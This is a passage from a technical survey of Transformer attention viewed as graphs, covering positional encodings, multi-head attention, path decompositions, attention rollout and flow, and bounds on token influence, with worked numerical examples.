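| Angle ψ | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 60° | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 180° | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

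Attention falls with distance in the first row, peaks at the previous token in the second and rises with distance in the third.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) argues against the common explanation that RoPE succeeds because it makes attention decay with distance. The paper proves that for any query and any distance, some key gives the largest attention weight at that distance. For queries and keys drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. Attention does decay when all queries and keys are the same constant vector, as in the first row of the table. *LLM Biases* (2026) likewise finds that distance alone does not determine which of two identical tokens receives more attention.

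Wu and colleagues derive a decay for RoPE, but they assume that each query and key start at almost the same angle and that the total rotation is at most half a turn. Over that range their decay factor stays above a fixed positive number. The unspecified constants in their bounds could therefore absorb it, so the result is compatible with decay but doesn't establish it.

Trained models use this flexibility. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found a head in the first layer where each token attends to the previous one, and a head in the last layer where each token attends to itself. Such heads rely on the fastest pairs, which turn by up to one radian per token, whereas the model as a whole relies mostly on the slowest pairs. Barbero and colleagues also proved that a head without positional encodings cannot form these patterns. For example, copies of a repeated word would have the same key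 in the first layer, so the head would give them equal scores and could not pick out the nearest one.

Mixing content and position can also hurt performance. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained models to find the character at a given offset from a named character in a string, such as three places to the left of "z". A model with RoPE reached 11% accuracy. In their alternative, PoPE, content sets only the lengths of the arrows, and position sets the angles, apart from a learned shift that is the same for all tokens. A model with PoPE reached 95%. The gain was much smaller on ordinary web text, where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million.

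Herasimchyk and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to remove content from models with RoPE. Setting the content scores to zero would also have removed the positions, so they had to use attention patterns averaged over many texts instead.

Even when the scores depend only on offsets, softmax makes the attention weights depend on absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that, under a causal mask, the sum in the softmax denominator has more terms for later tokens, and the first token can attend only to itself. In graph terms, a token's degree depends on its position. In the ALiBi example, the degrees are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the previous token receives a weight of 1/3 from token 2 but 2/7 from token 3. Without the mask, every sum has the same number of terms, but the sums can still differ. If the penalty applied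 in both directions, the degrees would be 1.75, 2 and 1.75, because the tokens at the ends have neighbours on one side only.

### How the encodings compare in small networks

In the label-finding test from the previous section, Wu and colleagues found that an ALiBi-style penalty of m = 0.8 reduced the bias towards early positions much more than RoPE did. The bias still grew with depth under both encodings. At m = 0.8, the predicted peak x* moves back by only about 0.8 tokens per extra layer.

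Accuracy differed less between the middle and last positions than between either of them and the first. This fits the theory, in which weight shifts from all the other tokens to the first.

They then trained two-layer networks on data that favoured the first, middle or last position. Networks with sinusoidal encodings or RoPE learned whichever preference the data contained, while those with just a causal mask again learned to favour only the start. Lee and Clark similarly distinguish how encodings represent order from how the architecture processes it, and warn that the architecture's processing can override what the encodings represent.

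### Order without any encoding

A causal model can recover the order of its tokens without positional encodings because the mask gives each token a different number of incoming edges. Token i has exactly i, counting its self-loop, so any reordering of the tokens changes the graph.

The last token needs at least two layers to benefit. In the first layer, it attends to all tokens with weights that don't depend on their order, so shuffling the earlier tokens leaves its output unchanged. By the second layer, the earlier tokens' representations already include information from the tokens before them.

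*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) proposes that the similarity of nearby tokens reveals their positions. In a simple case with uniform attention and perpendicular value vectors of length 1, the output for token i is the average of the first i value vectors, and its cosine similarity to the output for a later token j is √(i/j). For token 4, this similarity is 0.89 with token 5, 0.82 with token 6 and 0.5 with token 16.

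To test this, they trained six-layer networks on four tasks that depend on order, such as reversing a string of digits or finding where a digit first occurs. They measured how often the nearer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one. The rate rose from about 50% before the first layer to 80–95% after it in trained networks, and to at least 97% in untrained ones. The pattern disappeared when the initial weights were unusually large, plausibly because large weights can make attention far from uniform.

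An earlier hypothesis was that vector length encodes position. In the uniform example, the average of i vectors has length 1/√i, so later tokens have shorter vectors. Zuo and colleagues found this order in untrained networks, but much less reliably in trained ones. Both measurements show that a signal is available, but not that a network uses it.

Wu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a causal mask doesn't simulate a positional encoding and only favours early tokens. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the networks of Zuo and colleagues reached more than 90% accuracy on tasks that require positions throughout the string. The networks of Wu and colleagues had only two layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers between them, which may explain why they could not learn to favour the end of the sequence.

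### Sinusoids and the path graph

Graph Transformers also need to tell nodes apart. *A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* (2020) encodes each node by its entries in several eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, so nearby nodes have similar encodings. Researchers often describe these encodings as a generalisation of sinusoidal ones.

Geisler, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Meet Directed Graphs*, work out how close the two are. A sentence corresponds to a path graph, in which an undirected edge joins each token to the next. With its nodes numbered v = 0, …, n − 1, the eigenvectors of the unnormalised Laplacian D − A are

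±cos((v + ½)jπ/n), for j = 0, …, n − 1.

These are waves along the sentence, like the sinusoidal encodings, but their frequencies are evenly spaced and depend on the sentence length n, whereas the sinusoidal encodings use frequencies that form a geometric series and are the same for every sentence.

The more important difference is that an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary. For three tokens, the wave with j = 1 is proportional to (1, 0, −1), but (−1, 0, 1) is an equally valid eigenvector and swaps the values of the first and last tokens. The wave with j = 2, proportional to (1, −2, 1), has the same value at both ends. The encoding therefore does not distinguish the start of the sentence from the end. Sinusoidal encodings avoid this problem because they start from a known position and include both a sine and a cosine.

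*A Generalization of Transformer Networks to Graphs* randomly flips the signs of the eigenvectors during training so the model does not come to depend on them. Geisler and colleagues instead use a magnetic Laplacian, which records the direction of each edge with complex numbers. On a directed path, its eigenvectors gain a phase that changes steadily from the first node to the last, which restores the direction.

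### Rings of identical atoms

On a ring, each wave comes as a sine and a cosine with the same eigenvalue, and any rotation of the pair is equally valid. Choosing one pair amounts to choosing a starting atom, although the ring has none. Laplacian encodings can therefore give the atoms labels that have no basis in the graph.

Bismuth proves that if a model is equivariant, a node's share of the total attention is at most 1 divided by the size of its orbit, which is the set of nodes that the graph's symmetries can map it onto. Bismuth tested the consequences on rings of 8 to 24 identical atoms with identical bonds. All the atoms in such a ring form a single orbit, so in a ring of n atoms each must receive exactly 1/n of the attention, whatever the model has learned.

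Models with equivariant encodings, which are derived from random walks on the graph, spread their attention evenly, including the dot-product models that readily form attention sinks on real molecules. But a dot-product Transformer with Laplacian encodings put 0.999 of its attention on one atom, where an even split would have given each atom 0.04 to 0.13.

In two of the equivariant models, rounding errors grew until the attention was far from even. Repeating the calculation at higher precision restored the even pattern to within 0.001. The symmetry is exact in the algebra, but a network can amplify small numerical differences between nodes that should be identical.

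### Which results still apply to text

With any of these encodings, Â is still row-stochastic, so the Markov-chain reading and the Dobrushin bound still hold. The first-token theorem also holds, because RoPE preserves the lengths of queries and keys, and ALiBi's penalty is bounded in a text of fixed length. But the rate the theorem guarantees can become useless. If content scores are equal and the weight halves with each token of distance, the last of 100 tokens gives the first a weight of about 10⁻³⁰.

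Relative encodings also rule out the fast collapse that Dong and colleagues proved for attention without positions. Their proof relies on the rows of Â becoming equal as the features do. With ALiBi applied in both directions and three tokens with equal content scores, the rows are (4/7, 2/7, 1/7), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), however similar the tokens are. The difference between the two end tokens then shrinks by a factor of 3/7 per layer, which is exponential but not cubic. Absolute encodings don't prevent the fast collapse, because they are part of the features and fade with them.

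The edges no longer reflect content alone. A large weight between two words may mean only that they are next to each other in the text, as in Gemma's previous-token head, so an attention map is not by itself evidence that the words are related in meaning.

Theorems that rely on interchangeable nodes do not carry over to text either. Without a mask or encodings, a text of n identical words behaves like Bismuth's ring, and each word receives 1/n of the attention. The two-way ALiBi example keeps only the symmetry between the two ends, and its middle token receives about 11% more attention than either end. Absolute encodings or a causal mask can remove even that symmetry.

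## Can several attention heads be described by one graph?

Each attention head has its own graph and its own value-output matrix, and a Transformer layer adds the heads' outputs. A single graph describes this sum only in special cases. In general, the layer acts like a graph with several kinds of edge, some of which subtract one token's features from another's. Averaging the heads' attention matrices loses the differences between edge types, and a prediction based on the average can be the opposite of what the layer does.

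### The sum over heads

Since head h contributes Â_h X W_h, a layer with several heads outputs the sum

Σ_h Â_h X W_h.

If all heads have the same attention matrix Â, the sum equals ÂX(Σ_h W_h), which is one graph with one linear map. The sum also reduces to one graph if the value-output matrices are positive multiples of a single matrix, W_h = c_h W. It is then

(Σ_h c_h Â_h) X W = c Ā X W,

where c is the sum of the factors c_h, and Ā is the average of the attention matrices with weights c_h/c. Ā is row-stochastic, so it is the normalised adjacency matrix of a graph.

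With two heads and fixed attention matrices, the sum of the heads' outputs has the form BXW for every X only if the heads share Â or have proportional value-output matrices. With more heads there are other exceptions, such as when two heads cancel each other out.

A designer can enforce either condition, although training does not. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) uses the same value weights for all heads and adds their outputs. The stated reason is that attention weights alone do not indicate a feature's importance when each head uses different values.

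### Two heads that subtract

Suppose each token has a single feature. Head 1 attends only to the token itself and has a value-output weight of +1. Head 2 attends only to the previous token and has a weight of −1. The layer outputs x_i − x_(i−1), the difference between neighbours, whereas applying the average of the two attention matrices would give (x_i + x_(i−1))/2. The first token has no predecessor, so both heads attend to the token itself and their outputs cancel.

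| Token | Feature | Output of the two heads | Prediction of the averaged graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

With a residual connection, the features become 3, 7, 3 and 12, and their spread grows from 5 to 9. Attention rollout gives the residual and the averaged attention half the weight each, so its corresponding step predicts 3, 4.5, 4.25 and 7, a spread of 4.

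No single attention matrix Â can produce these differences, whatever its value-output weight w. Every non-zero entry in a row of wÂ has the same sign as w, but the differences require +1 for the token itself and −1 for its predecessor. Allowing negative edge weights in the normalised graph does not help, because the weights into each token would sum to zero, and random-walk normalisation would have to divide by that zero degree. The combined matrix is the Laplacian I − Â_2 of head 2's graph, so two ordinary heads can compute the same thing as one of the Laplacian heads in Zhang and Papyan's models.

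### Edges that carry matrices

When tokens have many features, token j contributes x_j M_ij to token i, where

M_ij = Σ_h (Â_h)_ij W_h.

Each edge thus has a d by d matrix. These matrices are all positive multiples of the same W when there is one head, but with several heads the mixture of the W_h can differ from edge to edge.

One graph can't always describe several attention heads, even when no weights are negative, because different heads can copy different features from different tokens. Suppose that tokens have two features, that head 1 copies the first feature from the token itself, and that head 2 copies the second feature from the previous token. A single attention matrix can't reproduce this, because it takes both features from the same tokens in the same proportions.

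Heads can also cancel each other out. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) disputes the common description of heads as independent, because the layer adds their contributions together before anything else uses them, and the output projection can make two contributions sum to zero. Two heads with large attention weights on the same token may therefore pass on nothing from it.

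### A graph with several kinds of edge

Graph researchers already had a model for edges of different kinds. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced relational graph networks for knowledge bases, which store facts such as "Mikhail Baryshnikov was educated at the Vaganova Academy". The people and institutions are nodes, and each relation, such as "educated at", is a type of edge. In the row notation used for attention, a layer computes

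σ(Σ_r Σ_j (1/c_ir) x_j W_r + x_i W_0),

where j runs over the neighbours of node i under relation r. The matrix W_r belongs to the relation, and c_ir is usually the number of those neighbours.

The formula closely resembles the multi-head sum. Relations correspond to heads, W_r to W_h, and 1/c_ir to the attention weights. The self-connection W_0 corresponds to the residual connection, which uses the identity instead of a learned matrix. An attention layer has no σ after the sum.

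The edges differ more, because a knowledge base supplies them with labels, whereas a head computes them from the tokens and need not correspond to any relation a person could name. A node with no neighbours under a relation receives nothing through it, but in a head each token's attention weights must sum to one. The head can get around this by attending to a sink token with a small value vector, which adds little to the output.

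Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspected that fixed weights of 1/c_ir partly caused the weak results on two of their four datasets, where the labelled nodes were connected only through nodes of high degree. They suggested replacing these with attention weights that sum to one over all neighbours and relations together. Multi-head attention normalises each head separately, so a larger weight in one head does not require smaller weights in another.

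To save parameters, they write every W_r as a combination of a few shared matrices. If there is only one shared matrix V, each W_r equals V times a number a_r. If all the a_r are also positive, the edge types merge into one weighted graph, as in the second special case above.

Several heads may together represent one graph, so the number of heads need not match the number of relations. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) studies how well queries and keys can store which tokens should attend to which. When there are many more items than feature dimensions, the signals for different edges interfere, and the interference grows with the number of edges assigned to each head. Splitting a fixed number of query and key dimensions among several heads can then reduce this interference, even if each query has only one correct target.

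### Convolution

Image networks often use convolution, which gives each pixel a weighted sum of the pixels around it. Each shift, such as "one pixel to the left", has its own weight matrix, which is the same everywhere in the image. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that K² heads with relative positional encodings can express any convolution over a K by K square of pixels.

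The proof assigns one shift Δ to each head. A pixel at offset δ gets the score −α‖δ − Δ‖², up to a constant that softmax cancels, so the attention weight at offset Δ approaches one as α grows. At α = 46, a pixel next to the target gets about 10⁻²⁰ of the attention. If each W_h is the convolution's matrix for that head's shift, the sum over heads equals the convolution. The same construction works for sequences with K heads and K shifts, and the two subtracting heads above are an example with K = 2.

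One head cannot reproduce every convolution that several heads can. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li et al., 2021) gives a short argument for the case where each token is a single pixel. For one output feature, a K by K convolution is a table with K² rows, one per shift, and d columns, one per input feature. Each head contributes a column of attention weights times a row of value-output weights, which is a table of rank one. H heads can therefore produce only tables of rank H or less. Some convolutions have rank min(K², d), so a 5 by 5 convolution can need 25 heads when d is at least 25.

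Besides rank, the signs of the weights are an obstacle. With a single input feature, every such table has rank one, so the bound requires only one head, but one head cannot subtract one neighbour from another. Two heads are enough in this case for any convolution away from the image's borders, because one can average the pixels that the convolution weights positively and the other can average those it weights negatively.

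Transformers for images usually take patches as tokens, and Li and colleagues prove that nine heads are enough to perform a convolution less than twice as wide as a patch. They consider that number realistic because ViT-Base, a standard model, has 12 heads. But their construction also requires every head to be at least as wide as a token's whole feature vector. Standard models split the features among the heads, so with 12 heads the rank of each W_h is at most a twelfth of the number of features.

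Cordonnier and colleagues also tested whether heads learn such patterns. They trained a six-layer attention network with nine heads per layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. The heads learned to attend to different positions in a grid around each pixel, and the network matched a standard convolutional network's accuracy of 93.8%. The design made this outcome likely, since attention depended only on position and each head started out focused near the pixel. A version with learned encodings also developed convolution-like patterns and reached 91.8%. When its attention also depended on content, accuracy fell to 87.1%, though that network was harder to train.

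### Four heads in Gemma 7B

Heads in language models can also have sharply different graphs. Arroyo and colleagues show four from Gemma 7B on the text "Hello! I've been well. I hope that you're doing well." In idealised form, they do the following:

| Head | What a token receives | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | its own features | 1 |
| Previous token | the features of the token before it | 1 |
| First token | the features of the start token | 0 |
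| Apostrophe | the features of an apostrophe just before it, otherwise those of the start token | 1 |

Averaging these four matrices gives most tokens a weight of ½ on the start token, ¼ on themselves and ¼ on their predecessor. None of the heads has this pattern. The four are selected examples, so they show how much heads can differ but not how common each type is.

Arroyo and colleagues also plotted the eigenvalues of several attention matrices from Gemma's early layers. Many were close to zero, and the survey calls these heads highly contractive. Under a causal mask, however, the eigenvalues are the weights that tokens give themselves. The idealised previous-token head has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0, yet it passes features along without blending them. With n tokens, it must be applied n − 1 times before all tokens become alike. Small eigenvalues are therefore weak evidence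 that a head mixes tokens strongly in a single layer.

Separate graphs may help a model learn. *Beyond Parallelism* (2025) treats each causal head as its own directed graph and compares single-head and multi-head models on toy datasets. The multi-head models performed better with the same number of trainable parameters.

### Paths through several layers

In a network that consists only of attention, inserting one layer's sum into the next gives a sum over every way of choosing one head per layer. Dong and colleagues write the output, apart from a bias shared by all tokens, as

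Σ_path (Â_(h_L) ⋯ Â_(h_1)) X (W_(h_1) ⋯ W_(h_L)).

Each of the H^L paths has a row-stochastic product of attention matrices and its own transformation of the features. If residual connections let paths skip layers, the identity is an extra choice in each layer and the number of paths rises to (H + 1)^L. Of these, C(L, l)·H^l pass through exactly l heads, where C(L, l) is the number of ways to choose l layers from L. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the total rises from about 8.9 trillion to 23.3 trillion. Only 144 paths pass through exactly one head, and one path skips every layer.

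Two layers of the subtracting heads, without a residual connection, have four paths. Choosing head 1 twice gives x_i, the two mixed choices each give −x_(i−1), and choosing head 2 twice gives x_(i−2). From the third token on, the output is

x_i − 2x_(i−1) + x_(i−2).

The averaged graph would instead give the same three tokens weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The features 3, 5, 4 and 8 have a spread of 5. The two layers turn them into 0, 2, −3 and 5, which increases the spread to 8, while the averaged graph reduces it to 2.25.

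The decomposition supports the collapse theorem for pure attention, where the paths collapse faster than their number grows, so the absolute differences between tokens vanish. The differences relative to the features the tokens share may not vanish, because the signs of the value-output matrices can make the shared parts cancel.

With skip connections, the decomposition does not guarantee that collapse will happen or that it won't. The path that skips every layer returns X unchanged, but other paths can cancel it. For example, if each token attends only to itself and W = −I, the head outputs −X, and adding the skip connection gives X − X = 0. Dong and colleagues also derive an upper bound for networks with skip connections, but describe it as too large to be informative. The decomposition also leaves out feed-forward layers, whose non-linear functions cannot be applied to each term of a sum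 separately.

To find out which paths matter, Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models on three tasks: memorising random labels for the words of 500 sentences, sorting eight letters, and finding which of ten points lie on the edge of their convex hull. They measured accuracy using only random samples of paths of a given length. With paths through one head, accuracy was above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while with long paths it was little better than guessing. They conclude that such a Transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

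That conclusion needs some care because the attention matrix in layer 6 depends on features that earlier layers have changed, so a path that uses only a head in layer 6 can still depend on those layers. Even if long paths predict poorly alone, they might also improve the full sum by correcting errors in the short ones.

### What averaging the heads keeps

Many analyses average the attention matrices of a layer's heads into one matrix, Ā = (1/H) Σ_h Â_h. Each row of Ā still sums to one, Ā still satisfies the causal mask, and, as Rola notes, its Dobrushin coefficient κ is at most the mean κ of the heads.

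The average can therefore suggest much stronger mixing than any of the heads performs. Suppose there are two tokens, and each token attends only to itself in head 1 and only to the other token in head 2. Head 1 keeps the features in place and head 2 swaps them, so both have κ = 1. Their average has the same row, (½, ½), for both tokens, so its κ is 0 and it predicts that the tokens become identical. But if the heads' value-output weights are +1 and −1, together they double the difference between the tokens.

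Averaging also blurs sharp patterns. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) proves that if the heads attend to entirely separate sets of tokens, their average covers all the sets and has higher entropy. For H heads, the entropy of each averaged row is the mean entropy of the heads' rows plus log H. If twelve heads each attend only to a different token, each has zero entropy, but their average has 3.6 bits. Softmax weights are never exactly zero without a mask, so real heads meet the theorem's condition only approximately.

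*GMAR* (2025) proposes a variant of attention rollout that weights heads by importance, arguing that equal averaging dilutes the important ones. This can keep an irrelevant head from obscuring a useful one. But an average with non-negative weights is still a row-stochastic matrix, so it cannot represent the two subtracting heads.

Ignoring the signs is legitimate when the aim is only an upper bound. Arroyo and colleagues bound how strongly an earlier token can influence a later one by adding up the attention weights of all heads and multiplying these totals along paths. Cancellation can only make the true influence smaller. For example, if two heads have the same attention matrix and opposite value-output matrices, their outputs cancel, but the bound on their influence is still above zero.

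### Recovering a head's contribution

Cirrincione argues that once a layer has added up its heads, later layers cannot recover their separate contributions, just as a sum of 5 could come from 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. Cirrincione measures the ambiguity in recovering one head by counting the numbers in the outputs of the other heads. In BERT-Base, with 512 tokens and 12 heads of 64 features each, this gives 512 × 11 × 64 = 360,448 per layer, or 704 per token.

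The accompanying theorem, that no linear map can recover a head's contribution from the sum, is false when the output projection is invertible. BERT-Base's 12 heads produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers per token, and the projection outputs the same number of features. Multiplying the sum by the inverse of the projection therefore returns all the head outputs, and another fixed matrix can select any one of them. Cirrincione acknowledges that the combined map is generally invertible and says the sum loses only the labels that show which component came from which head. The figure of 360,448 therefore measures how freely the other heads can vary, not how much information is lost.

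A similar theorem does hold after the residual connection if the old features can vary independently of the head outputs. A linear map that recovered one head's contribution would have to return zero whenever all the heads output zero, whatever the old features were. It would then return zero for every input, so it could not recover a nonzero contribution.

A researcher who runs the model can avoid the problem by recording each Â_h X W_h before the sum. Multiplying a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and its block of the output projection by the inverse leaves W_h unchanged. For example, a head's values could be ten times as large and its projection one-tenth as large without changing what the head contributes to the layer. Cirrincione confirmed numerically, on random weights of BERT-Base's size, that the layer's output stays the same up to rounding error under such changes. However,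 *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* measures head outputs before the output projection, where their size does depend on the choice of matrix.

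## Do paths through the attention graph show which tokens influence the output?

Paths through the attention graph show where information can travel, and their weights set an upper limit on how much one token can influence another. The actual influence can be far smaller, even zero, because the paths leave out the value-output matrices. Simple statistics of attention graphs can help detect false answers from language models, but they don't explain how the model produced them.

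### Rollout and flow

In the upper layers of a Transformer, each token's vector already mixes information from many words, so attention to position j is not the same as attention to the input word at position j. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced two methods for tracing attention back to the input words. Both use the lazy-walk matrix ½(I + Â) of each layer, with Â averaged over the heads.

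Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. This adds up all the paths from an output token back to an input token, weighting each path by the product of its edge weights.

Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge, the most that edge can carry. It computes the largest amount that can flow from an output token to an input token if every token in between passes on exactly what it receives. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight.

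For the three-token matrix from the earlier sections, the third row of ½(I + Â) is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the second column is (0.125, 0.8, 0.2). If two layers both use this matrix, three paths lead from output token 3 back to input token 2:

| Intermediate token | Weights on the path | Rollout (product) | Flow (smallest weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.125 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
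| 3 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 0.3125 | 0.5 |

The flows along the three paths can be added here because the paths share no edges. In deeper networks, paths share edges, and an algorithm has to find the best way to divide the capacity among them. Output token 3 has rollout weights of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.51 on the three input tokens, and flows of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.85. The flows for the three input tokens sum to more than one because the method computes each separately.

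Flow is also much slower to compute. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that, for L layers and n tokens, rollout takes on the order of Ln² operations and flow takes on the order of L²n⁴. For 12 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 12 million operations for rollout and 144 trillion for flow.

### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer without a causal mask to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". The model's prediction was computed from a special classification token and was right 96% of the time.

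To measure each word's importance, they replaced the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the classification token's weights on the words, averaged over 2,000 sentences:

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
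| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow did much better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer is much simpler and did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. In a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, the last layer's correlations with gradients, another measure of importance, were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

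*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these tests included no benchmark that defines importance independently of the model. It proposed a method that also uses gradients and can explain a particular class. Rollout can't do this because it never uses the classifier's output. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it gives the same weights for either animal.

Erel and colleagues report an independent benchmark that compares importance maps with outlines of the objects in ImageNet pictures. With the same type of image model, raw attention reached an accuracy of 67.8%, rollout 73.5% and the gradient-based method 79.7%. But a model may recognise a boat partly by the water around it, in which case a map that outlines only the boat would score well while misrepresenting what the model used. Replacing words is a more direct test of influence.

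### Ranking tokens by a random walk

Erel and colleagues rank the tokens within a single head by TokenRank, the stationary distribution of the head's Markov chain. This is the vector π of long-run weights from the earlier sections. In the three-token example, token 2 ranks first. Unlike the column sums of Â, TokenRank also includes indirect attention, just as Google's PageRank includes indirect links between web pages.

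A unique ranking that the walk reaches from any starting token requires two conditions. The walker must be able to get from every token to every other, and must not be confined to returning at multiples of some fixed number of steps. An unmasked softmax head meets both conditions because all its weights are positive, although rounding can turn very small weights into zeros. Erel and colleagues suggest the remedy that PageRank uses, which replaces Â with

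αÂ + (1 − α)11ᵀ/n.

With probability 1 − α, the walker now jumps to a random token.

To test the ranking, they removed the highest-ranked tokens step by step, setting their columns in the attention matrices to zero, and measured how fast image classifiers lost accuracy. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve relative to the intact model. A lower value means the method found tokens that mattered more.

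| Model family | Random order | Column sums | TokenRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| DINOv1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| DINOv2 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

TokenRank did best in every family, but ranking by column sums gave most of the same improvement over a random order. TokenRank also improved a method that guides an image generator with attention maps, reducing the distance between generated and real images from 52.5 to 50.1 on a standard measure. Images generated without any guidance were still closer to real ones, at 45.8.

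These experiments used image models, which have no causal mask. With a causal mask, TokenRank cannot usefully rank the tokens, because the walker eventually reaches the first token and stays there, so π = (1, 0, …, 0). Every other token scores zero, regardless of the text.

Random jumps break the tie but largely preserve the bias towards early tokens. With three tokens, uniform causal attention and α = 0.85, the scores are (0.81, 0.12, 0.07), even though each token attends equally to every token the mask allows. With α = 0.5, they are (0.53, 0.27, 0.20). The order comes entirely from the mask, and the sizes of the scores depend on α, which is not part of the model. Abnar and Zuidema warn of a similar bias in rollout and flow, and recommend correcting for the number of tokens that each token can attend to.

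### An upper limit on influence

The derivative of an output with respect to an input token measures how much a small change in that token affects the output. In their 2024 work on over-squashing, Barbero and colleagues proved an upper limit on this derivative, which Arroyo and colleagues restate in their survey. A simplified version follows from a layer with one head:

x_i′ = x_i + Σ_j Â_ij x_j W.

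Suppose that the features of token j change by a small amount and the attention weights stay fixed. The change reaches token i directly if i = j, and through attention with weight Â_ij. If W lengthens vectors by at most a factor w, the layer therefore multiplies the size of the change by at most

B_ij = δ_ij + wÂ_ij,

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

Over two layers, the change can travel through any intermediate token k. The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so the total effect is at most Σ_k B_ik B_kj, with the first factor from the second layer. Over L layers, the same argument gives

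‖∂y_n/∂x_i‖ ≤ C Σ_paths B⁽ᴸ⁾_(n,k_(L−1)) ⋯ B⁽²⁾_(k_2,k_1) B⁽¹⁾_(k_1,i).

Here y_n is the output for token n, and each path passes through one intermediate token after every layer except the last. The constant C accounts for the feed-forward layers and normalisation. Under a causal mask, only paths with i ≤ k_1 ≤ … ≤ n contribute.

In a real model, changing a token also changes the attention weights. If the features are bounded, this only makes the constants larger. Because of the derivative of softmax, a change in token j's key affects another token i in proportion to Â_ij. A change in token i's own query is part of the self-term δ_ii.

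When w = 1, the sum over paths equals 2ᴸ times the rollout weight. A rollout weight of zero therefore rules out influence. But for 32 layers, 2ᴸ is about 4.3 billion, so a small positive weight can still be compatible with a large influence.

A large weight does not prove influence either, because contributions along different paths can cancel. Take two tokens with one feature each. In both layers, both tokens attend only to token 1, and the value-output weight is 1 in the first layer and −½ in the second. The first layer turns x_1 into 2x_1 and x_2 into x_2 + x_1. The second layer then turns token 2 into

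x_2 + x_1 − ½ · 2x_1 = x_2.

Token 1 has no influence on the final value of token 2, yet rollout gives it 75% of the weight.

### Strong attention with little effect

Even without cancellation, a large attention weight may have little effect. Token j contributes Â_ij v_j to a head's output for token i, so the length of its value vector v_j matters as much as the weight. A weight of 0.8 on a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of length 1 contributes one of length 0.2. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) makes this point about attention sinks, which often have small value vectors.

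Very different attention weights can also produce the same output. Suppose a head with 64 value features attends to 1,000 tokens. The output fixes at most 64 linear combinations of the weights, and the requirement that the weights sum to one fixes one more. That leaves at least 935 independent directions in which the weights can change slightly without changing the output.

Researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's predictions. According to Biccari and colleagues, earlier studies show that attention can correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that quite different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions. Abnar and Zuidema cite Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) for the view that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation. They also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply from the same year for the view that attention can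 still offer "plausible and meaningful interpretations".

Many other rows of attention weights would have produced the same output, so the actual row can't be the only possible account of it. This doesn't show that the actual weights are irrelevant, since the model did use them and most other changes to them would alter the output. The alternatives might also be weights that the model's queries and keys could never produce.

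### A comparison with SHAP

A rollout through many layers often gives every output token nearly the same weights. Biccari and colleagues measured this in Transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and other health variables, each a token. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is zero when all output tokens have identical weights. For the average rollout, it fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. In the deeper models, rollout still gave an overall ranking of the variables, but it barely showed which ones mattered more to one output token than to another.

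The shared ranking did reflect training. Before training, the rollout weights were close to uniform, at an L1 distance of about 0.02 from equal weights. Training increased that distance to about 0.15. Rankings from training runs with different random initialisations correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80.

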